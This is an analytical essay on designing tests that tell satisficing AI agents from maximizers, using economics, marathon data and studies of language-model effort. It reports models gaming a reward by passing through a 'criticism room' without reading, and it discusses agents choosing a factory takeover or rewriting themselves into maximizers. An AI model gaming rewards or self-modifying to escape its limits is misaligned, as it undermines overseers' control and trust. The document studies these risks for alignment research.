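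The rewards had the same problem. Some models found that they could earn coins by going in and out of the criticism room without reading anything. Claude Sonnet 3.7 collected 1,150 coins per session on average, though it had hardly reacted to prices when it had to pay them. These results don't show whether any of the models satisfices. A test that could show this would have to give the agent a reason to care about the cost and charge it for what the tester is counting.

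### Harder problems take more work anyway

Researchers more often vary difficulty by giving models harder problems and counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If tokens are a cost to the model, a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level should use more of them as problems get harder, while a maximizer should use more up to a point and then fewer.

There is evidence of both patterns. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, token use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty for essentially every model. But *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that some models use fewer tokens on harder problems when they fail. Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts averaged 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest.

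The drop fits both a maximizer that judges that more effort isn't worthwhile and a satisficer that lowers its aspiration level or gives up. It does not fit a satisficer that requires a fixed chance of success and knows how hard the problem is. The comparison also covers only failures, and the easy problems that a model fails may be unusual.

The rise is even less informative, because a harder problem may just take more steps. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) distinguishes recognizing that a problem is difficult from deciding how long to keep working on it. Two agents can agree about which problems are hardest and still differ in when they persist.

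The exams in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) suggest that models do little of this deciding in advance. Models took exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a tighter budget on the longer ones. The correlation between difficulty and effort fell from 0.33 to 0.26 and then 0.11 as the budget tightened, whereas it should have held steady or risen if the models had been rationing their effort. The paper explains that a model keeps going once it has started a difficult question, but does not plan to give it more effort. A tester can avoid some of this ambiguity by keeping the problem the same and changing the price or reliability of each attempt.

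### When a larger payment is not worth more

Doubling the payment for success doubles the stakes only if the agent values the second $200 as much as the first. Suppose a maximizer has no use for more than $200. Raising the payment to $400 leaves its R at 20, so it still spends 3.00 units and stops at 95 percent, just as the satisficer does. But halving the payment to $100 lowers its R to 10 and its success level to 90 percent.

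In a less extreme case, the value keeps growing, but more slowly than the payment. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. The ratings show how a model maps money onto a scale of good and bad, though they aren't evidence that it feels anything. When nine models rated each amount in a separate prompt, their ratings grew roughly as the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37. A standard estimate of this power for people, based on their choices, is 0.88. When two of the models rated all the amounts together, the power was between 0.87 and 0.98, so their ratings were nearly proportional to the amount.

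The difference would greatly affect a stakes test. With a power of 0.2, doubling the payment raises its value by only 15 percent, and a maximizer that starts at 95 percent moves to 95.6. With a power of 0.95, it moves to 97.4. Models' choices may not have this problem, though. Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between a sure amount and a gamble, and five of the nine took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when its expected value was higher.

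A tester can use an agent's choices to estimate how it values money, instead of assuming that value is proportional to money. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) does this for models that accept or decline contracts. A model is indifferent between accepting and declining when its estimated chance of success is at the threshold where it starts to accept, so that threshold shows how it values the possible profit against the possible loss. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of success.

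Varying the difficulty also helps, since the payment stays the same. The maximizer with no use for more than $200 drops to a 90 percent success level at h = 2, and the satisficer does not. But this relies on the agent's dislike of cost being proportional to the cost. For the earlier agent whose dislike of cost levels off at 15, raising the difficulty from 1 to 10 lowers its success level only from 96 to 87.5 percent. At h = 15 it would spend any amount. A tester could easily mistake this maximizer for a satisficer with a high aspiration level.

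### Aspiration levels that move

So far the satisficer has had a fixed aspiration level, but Simon's satisficer adjusts its level with experience. It might also set a higher standard when more is at stake, as people do when they check a passport application more carefully than a shopping list. Suppose its aspiration level is a = 1 − 1/R, where R is the stakes. It then aims for 95 percent when the stakes are 20 and 97.5 percent when they are 40. At a difficulty of 1, a maximizer would choose the same success rates, and the two would match at any stakes above 1. The tester can still tell them apart by raising the difficulty to 2. At stakes of 20, the satisficer would still aim for 95 percent, while a maximizer would accept 90.

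If the aspiration level also falls as tasks get harder, so that a = 1 − h/R, the two agents settle on the same success level in every condition, though they may reach it at different speeds. A maximizer that knows how much harder the tasks have become adjusts its effort on the next task, whereas a satisficer that learns from experience first has to discover that success now takes more effort.

Suppose that after each task, this satisficer moves its aspiration level halfway toward the level a maximizer would choose. When the difficulty rises from 1 to 2, it aims for 95 percent on the first task, 92.5 on the second and 91.25 on the third. Over ten tasks it averages 91 percent, compared with the maximizer's 90. The averages are almost the same, but the two differ by 5 points on the first task, so the tester should announce the new difficulty before that task and analyze the first choice separately.

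This only works if the agent remembers its earlier tasks. Many AI agents don't, so their aspiration levels cannot adjust between runs unless the prompt includes a record of what happened. Such an agent could still set its level based on the prompt's description of the stakes and difficulty, but then it would adjust on the first task, as a maximizer would.

An aspiration level that rises with the stakes is also less reassuring than a fixed one. Under the rule a = 1 − 1/R, a satisficer with stakes of a million units aims for a 99.9999 percent chance of success, so, like the maximizer it resembles, it may check its paperclips many times before it stops.

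### Stakes that the model ignores

A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level does not react to higher stakes, but neither does an agent that doesn't believe the stakes are real. This is a serious problem with language models, because promises of money often have no effect on how well they work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. Offering money for each correct answer made no detectable difference. On some tasks the models had no room to improve. For example, they got every addition right without the offer. The experimenters also set reasoning effort to "high" wherever it was adjustable, which left less room for an incentive to increase it.

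Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more careful test. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a utility scale to each model's choices. The scales predicted 94 percent of the choices not used in the fitting. Then the models wrote essays, grant abstracts and other pieces for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other language models judged the entries without being told what was at stake.

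If the models had worked harder for outcomes they preferred, the judges should have favored those entries, but the judges chose them 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, the judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time. So the models could produce better work, but the prospect of a preferred outcome didn't lead them to do it. Perhaps they did not believe in the sponsor, or perhaps their choices between outcomes have little to do with how hard they work. Either way, a tester who varied these stakes would see no reaction and could wrongly conclude that the models were satisficing.

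Disbelief is less likely to explain the exam results in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, where the stakes were just the points for each question. Effort still had almost no relation to points, with correlations of 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three exam lengths. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found that promising $1,000 for a task made several older models more likely to choose it, but did not consistently improve their work on it. Malenfant's models also reacted to stakes when choosing between two actions. Stakes may influence what a model chooses more than how much effort it makes. If so, a tester should offer additional attempts as explicit purchases rather than rely on effort as a measure.

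Even then, an agent might buy the same number of attempts out of habit. If the price of each attempt in the running example rises from $1 to $2 and the agent still buys thirty, its chance of success stays at 95 percent, as a satisficer's would. The tester can rule out habit by keeping the price at $1 and raising each attempt's chance of failure from 90.5 to 95.1 percent, which doubles the number of attempts needed for a given chance of success. The satisficer then buys 60 attempts to stay at 95 percent, while the maximizer buys 46 and accepts 90 percent. An agent that buys thirty out of habit has a 78 percent chance of success.

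## Look for choices that cluster at one success level

If a tester runs an agent at many difficulties, the success levels of a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level should cluster at one level, while those of the maximizer with R = 20 should spread out. But a maximizer's success levels can also cluster if the value it places on success drops abruptly at some level.

### A maximizer with a kink

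An expected utility maximizer values every percentage point of success probability equally, so an abrupt drop in the value of each additional point makes more sense when success comes in degrees. Imagine an agent that processes large batches of invoices, where its success level is the share it gets right. More checking always catches some of the remaining errors, and the earlier curve p = 1 − e^(−c/h) still applies. The client cares a lot about accuracy up to 95 percent and much less about accuracy beyond that. Each percentage point is worth 0.3 units of cost to the agent below 95 percent and 0.1 above it, or 30 and 10 units per whole unit of success. Economists call the change at 95 percent a *kink*, because a graph of value against success bends sharply there.

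This agent still maximizes value minus cost. At 95 percent, the curve rises by 0.05/h per unit of cost, so one more percentage point costs about 0.2·h units. The agent stops at exactly 95 percent if that price is too high for the points above the kink but not for the points below it:

0.1 ≤ 0.2·h ≤ 0.3, so 0.5 ≤ h ≤ 1.5

| Difficulty h | Smooth maximizer (R = 20) | Kinked maximizer | Satisficer (a = 95%) |
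|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.8% | 97.5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 92.5% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 93.3% | 95% |

Between difficulties of 0.5 and 1.5, the kinked maximizer and the satisficer make identical choices, but outside that range the kinked maximizer no longer chooses 95 percent. At h = 2, the last point before 95 percent costs about 0.4 units, more than it is worth, so the agent settles for 93.3 percent. At h = 0.25, a point beyond 95 percent costs only about 0.05 units, so the agent continues to 97.5 percent.

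If the tester draws difficulties evenly from 0.25 to 2, the kinked maximizer ends at exactly 95 percent success in 57 percent of its tasks. The smooth maximizer comes within half a percentage point of that level in only 11 percent. A cluster at 95 percent therefore rules out the smooth maximizer, but the tester needs the easiest and hardest tasks to separate the kinked maximizer from the satisficer.

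How easy and how hard those tasks must be depends on the size of the kink. The kinked maximizer values a point three times as much below 95 percent as above it, so it stays at 95 percent over a threefold range of difficulty. If the ratio were 100, the range would be a hundredfold, and a tester's tasks could easily all fall within it. An agent that stays at 95 percent from h = 0.25 to h = 2 could still be a maximizer, but only if it values a point at 0.4 units or more just below 95 percent and at 0.05 or less just above it.

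The value of success can also jump. Suppose the smooth maximizer with R = 20 gets a bonus worth 1 unit for reaching 95 percent. On tasks easier than h = 1, it passes 95 percent anyway, so the bonus changes nothing. On harder tasks, it spends extra to reach 95 percent until h is about 2.7, where its success level drops to 86 percent. Unlike a kink, a jump therefore leaves a gap below the cluster, with no choices between 86 and 95 percent.

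Economists often model an aspiration level as a jump of this kind. Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, added the overall probabilities of ending above and below an aspiration level to the usual expected utility formula. They found that the resulting model is equivalent to expected utility with a discontinuous utility function. An agent can therefore have an aspiration level in their sense and still be a maximizer.

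### Marathon runners

The largest body of evidence that people's choices cluster comes from marathons. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, analyzed 9,524,071 finishing times, mostly from 2000 to 2013. Talent, training, courses and weather all vary, so a given time is much harder for some runners than for others. If runners only weighed a faster time against the effort it took, the distribution of their times should be smooth. Instead, the times cluster just under round numbers. About 51 percent more runners finished in the minute before three hours than in the minute after.

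To measure these piles, Allen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the times within eight minutes of each round number, leaving out the four minutes just before it. They then compared the curve with the number of runners who finished in those four minutes. The excess was 24.6 percent just under three hours and 13.1 percent just under four hours, or about 47,000 extra finishers. It was 11.1 percent just under 3:30 but only 1.0 percent just under 3:20, which is a less natural goal. A tester could use the same method on an AI agent's success levels.

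Some of the clustering comes from effort near the finish. Most runners slow down over the last 2.2 kilometers. Those on pace for almost exactly four hours slowed by 6 to 8 percent, compared with 8 to 11 percent for those on pace to finish somewhat earlier or later.

Runners also seem to change their goals during a race. At the 2007 Chicago Marathon, the temperature approached 90 degrees Fahrenheit, and 98.7 percent of runners ran the second half slower than the first. Only 3.2 percent of the surveyed runners in that race met their goals. Finishing times still clustered at 4:00, 4:30 and 5:00. Runners who could no longer reach their original goal apparently adopted a slower one, as Simon's satisficer would.

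None of this shows that the runners were satisficers. Allen and colleagues model every runner as an optimizer who chooses the time with the greatest benefit minus cost. They show that times cluster at a round number if the benefit jumps or kinks there, or levels off quickly after it.

The clustering may not reflect how the typical runner behaves either. When Allen and colleagues fitted their model to times around four hours, the best fit had only 6 percent of runners treating four hours as special. They caution that this share is uncertain, because a larger group of runners who care less about the goal could produce a similar pattern. Even so, a tester who pools results from several AI models could find a cluster when most of the models have no kink.

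### Risk-taking above and below the level

An aspiration level can also affect which risks an agent takes. Suppose the invoice agent must choose between two equally costly methods for a single batch. The familiar method gets 90 percent right. The new one is equally likely to get 80 or 98 percent right, for an average of 89. A smooth maximizer chooses the familiar method. An agent that needs 95 percent has a reason to gamble on the new method, because only that method could reach 95.

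Now suppose the familiar method gets 96 percent right, and the new one is equally likely to get 94 or 100, for an average of 97. The smooth maximizer switches to the new method. The agent that needs 95 percent can stay with the familiar method, which already meets that level.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyzed an algorithm that changes its attitude to risk in this way, called *risk-sensitive satisficing*. The algorithm chooses repeatedly among options whose success rates it can learn only by trying them. It gives each option the score

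n·(m − a)

where n is the number of times it has tried the option, m is the option's average success so far, and a is the aspiration level. It then picks the option with the highest score.

In their example, the algorithm has tried option A seven times, with an average of 0.4, and option B twice, with an average of 0.6. If the aspiration level is 0.7, both options fall short. A scores −2.1 and B scores −0.2, so the algorithm picks B, the option it has tried less often. If the aspiration level is 0.3, both options are good enough. A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.6, so the algorithm picks A, even though A has the lower average.

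A tester usually can't set an AI agent's aspiration level directly, but can get the same effect by changing the payoffs. For example, the tester could leave the level at 0.7 and add 0.4 to the payoff of every try, successful or not. If the agent applies the bonus to its past results as well, the averages become 0.8 and 1.0, the scores become 0.7 and 0.6, and the algorithm switches from B to A. A smooth maximizer has no reason to switch, because the bonus is the same for both options.

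The test also needs an option that is good enough but not the best. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that if at least one option has a true success rate above the aspiration level, the algorithm eventually settles on options that are good enough. If only the best option is good enough, a maximizer that has learned the success rates makes the same choice.

The switch may never appear if no option is good enough. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) simulated the algorithm with eight options and an aspiration level of 1.0, which none of them could exceed. The standard version never stopped exploring, and its losses relative to always choosing the best option kept growing. A version that lowered its aspiration level in response to its results lost less. Shinriki and colleagues did not fit the algorithm to behavioral data, so their simulations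 illustrate the switch but do not show that any animal or person works this way.

Some evidence suggests that animals make a similar switch. Shinriki and colleagues cite studies in which animals tended to prefer variable food sources when they expected to get less food than they needed, and reliable sources when they expected to get enough. But a maximizer could do this too. If a bird needs ten seeds to survive the night, a guaranteed eight will not save it, but an even chance of four or twelve gives it a 50 percent chance of survival, so a bird that maximizes its chance of survival would take the gamble.

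Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, make the same point in general terms. They use standard expected utility theory, with a threshold between success and failure, and define attitudes toward success and failure by a local reversal of risk attitude. The earlier maximizer with a 1-unit bonus for reaching 95 percent shows such a reversal. In the first invoice choice, it values the familiar method at 18 and the new one at 18.3, so it takes the riskier new method. In the second, it values the familiar method at 20.2 and the new one at 19.9, so it takes the safer familiar method. This switch is evidence that a particular success level matters to the agent, but such a level can matter to both satisficers and maximizers.

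### Looking for the jump in the laboratory

Experiments with people have produced mixed evidence of such levels. Researchers often assume that people have an aspiration level at zero, the border between losing and winning money. If utility jumps there, turning a loss of a few cents into a gain of a few cents should make a lottery much more attractive.

Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, used this discontinuity to test the assumption in two experiments. Their lotteries varied in how many possible outcomes they had and whether the probabilities were round numbers. They found no support for an aspiration level at zero, even with complex lotteries, where people might be expected to rely on a simple rule. The overall results were consistent with prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. They were also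 consistent with people having different aspiration levels.

Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, did find signs of a jump at zero. In one experiment, 141 students chose between two lotteries, each with four equally likely outcomes:

| Lottery | Outcomes | Chance of loss | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance of loss | −45, +0.50, +1, +52 | 25% | 2.13 |
| High chance of loss | −40, −1, −0.50, +56 | 75% | 3.63 |

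Although the second lottery had the higher average payoff, 68.8 percent chose the first. Zeisberger then changed the small outcomes so that both lotteries had the same chance of loss. The share choosing the first lottery fell to 41.8 percent when that chance was 75 percent, and to 51.1 percent when it was 25 percent. Most people's preference for the first lottery therefore seems to have depended on its lower chance of loss.

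The difference between the two studies may come from the task. Zeisberger's students chose between lotteries, while Diecidue and colleagues' participants put a value on them. But a test that assumes everyone has the same aspiration level can miss aspiration levels that vary between people.

The levels may also change over time. In *Aspirations as reference points*, 172 people stated a personal aspiration level and then made six risky choices. That level was their main reference point in the early choices, but their starting wealth became more important later. For AI agents, it is therefore better to estimate the level separately for each model and check whether it stays the same over a long series of tasks.

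### Pass marks and other false clusters

The test can create a cluster. Suppose a grader pays the invoice agent 20 units if it gets at least 95 percent of a batch right, and nothing otherwise. A maximizer of payment minus cost stops at exactly 95 percent, because further accuracy earns nothing. Reaching 95 percent costs about 3·h units at difficulty h, so the agent aims for 95 percent at every difficulty up to about 6.7 and attempts nothing harder. Because it stops at 95 percent even on very easy tasks, those tasks won't distinguish it from a satisficer.

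The remedy is to change the pass mark, tell the agent, and check whether the cluster moves with it. A maximizer's success rate will follow the mark, down to 90 percent or up to 98 percent. A satisficer with its own aspiration level of 95 percent will stay there in both cases, even though it fails when the mark is 98 percent.

Allen and colleagues could not move a pass mark, so they compared runners who faced different ones. To qualify for the Boston Marathon, most runners have to finish another marathon within a time limit that depends on their age and sex. These limits often fall on round numbers, so they might have caused the clustering. When Allen and colleagues excluded runners whose limit was a round number, the excess just under 3:10 fell from 7.2 to 5.0 percent, but the excess at other round numbers hardly changed.

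From 1997 to 2012, the Boston Marathon ignored the seconds in qualifying times, so a runner with a limit of 3:10 could qualify with 3:10:59. If qualifying had caused the cluster, the excess should have been largest just before 3:11. But it was 6.2 percent in the four minutes before 3:10 and only 4.1 percent in the four minutes before 3:11.

Runners in large races have two finishing times. The clock time begins at the official start, and the chip time begins when the runner crosses the starting line, often several minutes later. Runners usually time themselves from the starting line, and the cluster appeared mainly in chip times. Among runners whose two times differed by at least two minutes, the excess just under four hours was 12.6 percent in chip times and 1.0 percent in clock times.

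If an AI agent's choices cluster at the pass mark and move when the mark moves, the agent may still be a satisficer that has adopted the mark as its aspiration level. The tester can check by cutting the payment. If the payment falls from 20 units to 2 at h = 1, the maximizer gives up, but a satisficer that has adopted the mark still spends 3 units.

A short list of options can also create a cluster. In the earlier example of independent attempts, suppose the agent can buy attempts only in packs of ten for $10. A smooth maximizer then buys three packs, for a 95 percent chance of success, whenever the stakes are between about $117 and $318, so the tester could nearly triple the stakes without changing the agent's choice.

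Selling attempts one at a time mostly solves this. If that is impossible, the tester can change the size of the packs. With packs of seven for $7, a maximizer with stakes of $200 buys four and stops at 93.9 percent. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 95 percent needs a fifth pack, which takes it to 97.0 percent.

Round numbers in the prompt are another possible cause of a cluster. If the prompt describes a good result as "around 95 percent", the agent may treat that number as the requested level. The tester can leave the number out of some runs and replace it with 93.7 percent in others. If the cluster disappears in the first group and moves to 93.7 percent in the second, it came from the prompt.

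Agents may also round their estimates. An agent that reports a 95 percent chance of success might have a true chance of 93 or 97 percent, so its reports could cluster even if its choices do not. Allen and colleagues preferred chip times to runners' reports for the same reason. With an AI agent, the tester can calculate the success level from the number of attempts it buys, or count how many invoices it gets right, instead of relying on its reports.

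## Offer more success after the threshold is met

A satisficer that has reached its aspiration level has no reason to accept further cost for more success, while a maximizer will accept it if it is low enough. A tester can therefore let an agent reach its usual level of success, offer it a higher one, and lower the added cost step by step to zero.

### Falling prices

Suppose an agent has spent 3 units to reach a 95 percent chance of success, and the tester offers to raise that to 99 percent for a further price. A maximizer with a tradeoff rate of R = 20 values the four extra percentage points at 0.8 units, so it accepts any price up to that amount. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 95 percent refuses at any price, however small, because it has already reached that level.

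Under the acceptance rule, a maximizer that refuses an offer at cost c must have an R of at most c/Δp. The lower the cost at which the agent still refuses, the more maximizers we can rule out.

| Price refused for a rise from 95 to 99 percent | Maximizers that would also refuse |
|---|---|
| $10 | Those that value success at less than $250 |
| $4 | Less than $100 |
| $1 | Less than $25 |
| $0.01 | Less than $0.25 |
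| $0 | None |

On its way to 95 percent, the agent paid nearly $2 each for its last points. If it then refuses four more for $5 in total, it can't value every point equally, which rules out the smooth maximizer. But the maximizer described earlier, with a kink at 95 percent, values each further point at only $1, so it would also refuse the four points at $5 but accept them at $3. A maximizer with a sharper kink would accept them only at an even lower price.

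Small prices are especially misleading when the agent is already close to certain success. At p = 0.999, the probability of success can rise by at most 0.001, which the maximizer with R = 20 values at 0.02 units, or 20 cents. It therefore refuses to pay 0.05 units, or 50 cents, even for guaranteed success. An observer who sees it refuse with $200 at stake might well conclude that it was satisfied with 99.9 percent.

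All the remaining success is worth R·(1 − p), which is one unit when p is 95 percent but only 0.02 units when p is 99.9 percent. If an agent insists on reaching 99.9 percent before it stops, the tester can raise the stakes to make the remaining gain worth having. Otherwise, reading and evaluating the offer could cost more than the offer is worth, and the agent would have a good reason to ignore it.

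### A free improvement

A maximizer with R above zero accepts any free increase in its probability of success, however low its R. If an agent refuses such an increase, we can rule out even a maximizer with a very sharp kink, provided that the maximizer would still put some value on further success and the increase is really free.

*A Perfect Sale*, a thought experiment in *We Are Optimizers*, shows what a "really free" improvement requires. Moe has five offers for his house, each 20 percent higher than the last. All five are available at once, no buyer can back out, Moe knows this, and only the price matters to him. A tester needs the same conditions. The agent should see the 95 percent and 99 percent plans side by side, with equal costs and the same number of steps, and have good reason to believe both figures.

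It also matters when the better option is offered. In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum finds it hard to defend choosing the worse of two ice creams when they are equally priced and equally fattening. But suppose you have already bought the worse one and are leaving the store when a shipment of the better one arrives. It seems reasonable to keep what you have, even if the store gives easy refunds. An AI agent that has already prepared a 95 percent plan may likewise keep it because switching takes work.

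If the plans are shown side by side, Simon's satisficer will probably take the better one, as his house seller takes the best of the offers that arrive on the same day. Accepting the better plan is therefore only weak evidence of maximizing, although refusing it is strong evidence against maximizing.

Other satisficers have no such tie-breaker. If both plans are good enough, they might take whichever is listed first or pick at random. The tester should repeat the offer many times and shuffle the order. A maximizer takes the 99 percent plan every time. An agent that picks at random takes it about half the time, so its chance of taking it twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

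The tester can also offer less success with no reduction in cost. *Other-izing*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an agent that approves any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. If it has a policy worth 0.98, it will also approve randomly replacing that policy with a worthless one up to 3 percent of the time. The article treats this as a defect because the agent gives up success and gains nothing, but the behavior is useful in a test because no maximizer of success would do the same.

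Lowering the chance of success without changing the cost also helps to separate satisficing from carelessness. A satisficer with a threshold of 95 percent may accept a drop from 98 to 96 percent, but it should object to a drop from 98 to 94. A careless agent may accept both.

*Satisficing and substantive values* (2014) distinguishes an absolute satisficer, which has no need to improve anything once it is above its threshold, from a comparative satisficer, which must still make some reasonable percentage of the best possible improvement. Suppose that percentage is 50, the agent is at 95 percent, and it can move to any whole number up to 100 for free. The comparative satisficer will settle for 98 but not for 97. If the tester offers only 95 and 100, it will take 100 and look like a maximizer, so it is better to offer more options.

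### Capped utility and the pink car

Two agents can seem to stop once they have enough success and still respond differently to a free improvement. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* illustrates this with an AI whose task is to paint one car pink.

One way to limit such an AI is to cap its utility. It gets 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to 0.999. If it gives costs no weight, it will turn all the matter it can reach into pink cars to raise that chance even slightly.

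The threshold can also apply to expected utility itself, so that the AI may carry out any plan that gives at least a 0.95 probability of a pink car. The table compares these two agents with one that values every additional pink car, when all the offers are free.

| Free offer | Values every pink car | Capped utility | Threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second pink car, with no change in the chance of the first | Accepts | Indifferent | Indifferent |
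| Chance of one pink car rises from 0.999 to 0.9999 | Accepts | Accepts | Indifferent |
| Chance falls from 0.999 to 0.96 | Refuses | Refuses | Indifferent |
| Chance falls from 0.96 to 0.94 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Offering more cars distinguishes the capped agent from the one that wants as many as possible, but only a change in probability distinguishes the capped agent from the threshold agent. The offer has to be free or nearly free. With R = 20, the rise from 0.999 to 0.9999 is worth 18 cents to the capped agent, so at any higher price it refuses the offer, just as the threshold agent does. A rise from 0.96 to 0.9999 is a better test, because an agent might treat 0.999 and 0.9999 as the same number.

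When the agent can produce different amounts of something, long shots also separate the two designs. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* distinguished capping the expected number of paperclips at nine from capping the number in each outcome before taking the expectation. A 1 percent chance of 1,000 paperclips and a 99 percent chance of none gives an expected ten, so an agent that needs an expected nine accepts the gamble. An agent with capped utility counts the 1,000 paperclips as nine, so it values the gamble at only 0.09 and much prefers nine paperclips for certain.

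### Extreme plans and self-modification

The threshold agent still faces Bostrom's objection that nothing guarantees it will choose a modest plan. LessWrong's article adds that such an agent would often find it just as easy to take the highest-ranked plan as a random good one. If a tester offers a plan to paint one car and a plan to take over a paint factory, and both have at least a 95 percent chance of success, an agent that picks at random will choose the factory takeover half the time.

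Armstrong's argument that satisficers tend to become maximizers applies the same reasoning to changes in the agent itself. If U is what the agent values, he claims that

E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

where E stands for the expected value. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. The exception is a world where others punish an agent for being a maximizer. So if a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its target, it can also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer and letting that maximizer carry out the strategy. If the strategy is complicated and the change is simple, the change is the easier route.

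Another commenter gave an example where a satisficer has to become a maximizer. Sally goes on a game show and wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses an opening coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she will take the nine, so her expectation before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer, she would turn down the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

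If Sally could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to turn down the nine. She would then act as a maximizer does in this game without needing to rewrite herself. The example also depends on her falling short of her target. When a commenter asked why a satisficer would change if it was already doing well enough, Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet its requirement, while staying as it was might not. That is a reason to change only when staying the same falls short. Above the target, his argument shows that a satisficer has no objection to becoming a maximizer, which is weaker than wanting to become one.

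An agent that turns down a free rise from 95 to 99 percent can still be dangerous, because it might accept a maximizing successor that would take every free improvement it could find. Arbital calls satisficing "reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable", meaning that a satisficer will approve a successor like itself but may also approve a maximizer. A tester can check for this in a simulation by offering to hand the rest of the task to either kind of successor.

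### Does every satisficer maximize something?

One objection to the whole project is that a satisficer is just a maximizer whose utility function equals 1 above its threshold and 0 below. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a commenter suggested an agent that maximizes the probability that its utility U exceeds some level u. The reply was that this agent is an ordinary maximizer of expected V, where V is a new utility equal to 1 if U exceeds u and 0 otherwise.

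That is correct for the agent in question, which resembles the AI with capped utility. It wants the highest possible chance of clearing the bar, so it accepts a free improvement in that chance. It is not correct for an agent with a threshold on its probability of success. Suppose a task can only succeed or fail. The expected utility of a plan is then

p·U(success) + (1 − p)·U(failure)

Expected utility graphed against p is a straight line. That line would have to be flat for the threshold agent to be indifferent between 95 and 99 percent, but the agent also prefers both to 90 percent, so the line would have to rise. So no utility function that depends only on success and failure can represent the agent's preferences.

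A defender of the objection can assign utility to plans instead of outcomes, giving 1 to every plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success and 0 to the rest. This always works, for much the same reason that Rubinstein could represent satisficing over sets as maximizing a preference. But it only restates the satisficer's rule, and it doesn't make the agent accept a free improvement or worry about the last one-in-a-billion chance of failure.

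The objection is more interesting if its supporters must write down the utility function before the test and use it to predict new choices. Suppose an agent with R = 20 refuses a free rise from 95 to 99 percent. A critic might explain this by a taste for moderation that subtracts 1 unit of utility whenever the agent takes a higher offer. The four points are worth 0.8, so refusing maximizes the agent's utility. But this function also predicts that the agent will refuse a free rise from 92 to 95 percent, which is worth 0.6. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 95 percent would accept that rise. If the agent accepts it, the critic can say that the taste for moderation applies only once the agent has reached 95 percent, but that change adds an aspiration level to the utility function.

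Michael Slote, who defended a strong form of satisficing, answered a similar objection about people. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (Slote 1985), he considers the claim that someone who turns down a good thing is still maximizing preference satisfaction, because they prefer not to have it. He compares this to the claim that a man who dies to save others must be seeking his own greatest good because he preferred to save them. Philosophers reject that argument, and Slote thought they should reject the one about moderation too.

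### Can it be rational to refuse a free improvement?

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would ever refuse something better at no cost. If it never would, a tester should expect even a well-designed satisficer to accept free improvements, so accepting them would reveal little about whether an agent is a satisficer or a maximizer.

In Slote's simplest example, a person at work in the afternoon has a refrigerator full of free snacks next to the desk and would enjoy one. The person isn't dieting, busy or worried about spoiling dinner, but declines because they are fine as they are. In a second example, the hero of a fairy tale has one wish and asks for enough money to live comfortably, though he knows more would make him better off. Slote thought neither choice had to be irrational. Philip Pettit objected that the hero has a reason to want moderate wealth but none to prefer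 it to great wealth. Slote replied that, for a moderate person, the fact that great wealth is far more than he needs can be that reason.

Slote did not extend this to every free improvement. He saw no reason for a moderate seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 for a house to refuse the higher one, partly because the seller can't be sure of never needing the extra $10,000. An agent with a 95 percent chance of success seems more like the seller than the hero, because it could still fail and might need the extra chance. So even Slote's moderate agent might take the 99 percent plan.

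Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, defends satisficing only as a rule for when to stop looking. A person in a cafeteria line can sensibly take the first adequate meal and get on with the day. But once the options are known, Schmidtz sees no point in taking a worse one. He argues that a seller who prefers an offer of $210,000 to one of $200,000 can't justify taking the smaller offer because it is satisfactory, since the larger one is satisfactory too. Tenenbaum agrees about a similar pair of offers and notes that Slote later changed his views.

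*We Are Optimizers* argues that if Moe prefers the fourth of his five offers to the third because it is 20 percent higher, he has the same reason to prefer the fifth to the fourth. He might say he prefers the fourth because that buyer is a friend, but then selling to the friend may be his best option overall, which would make him an optimizer. The paper adds that anyone who argues for satisficing from behavior has to prove both that the behavior is rational and that it can't be optimizing. Someone testing an AI agent only has to prove that the behavior can't be optimizing, since an agent can satisfice whether or not it is rational to do so.

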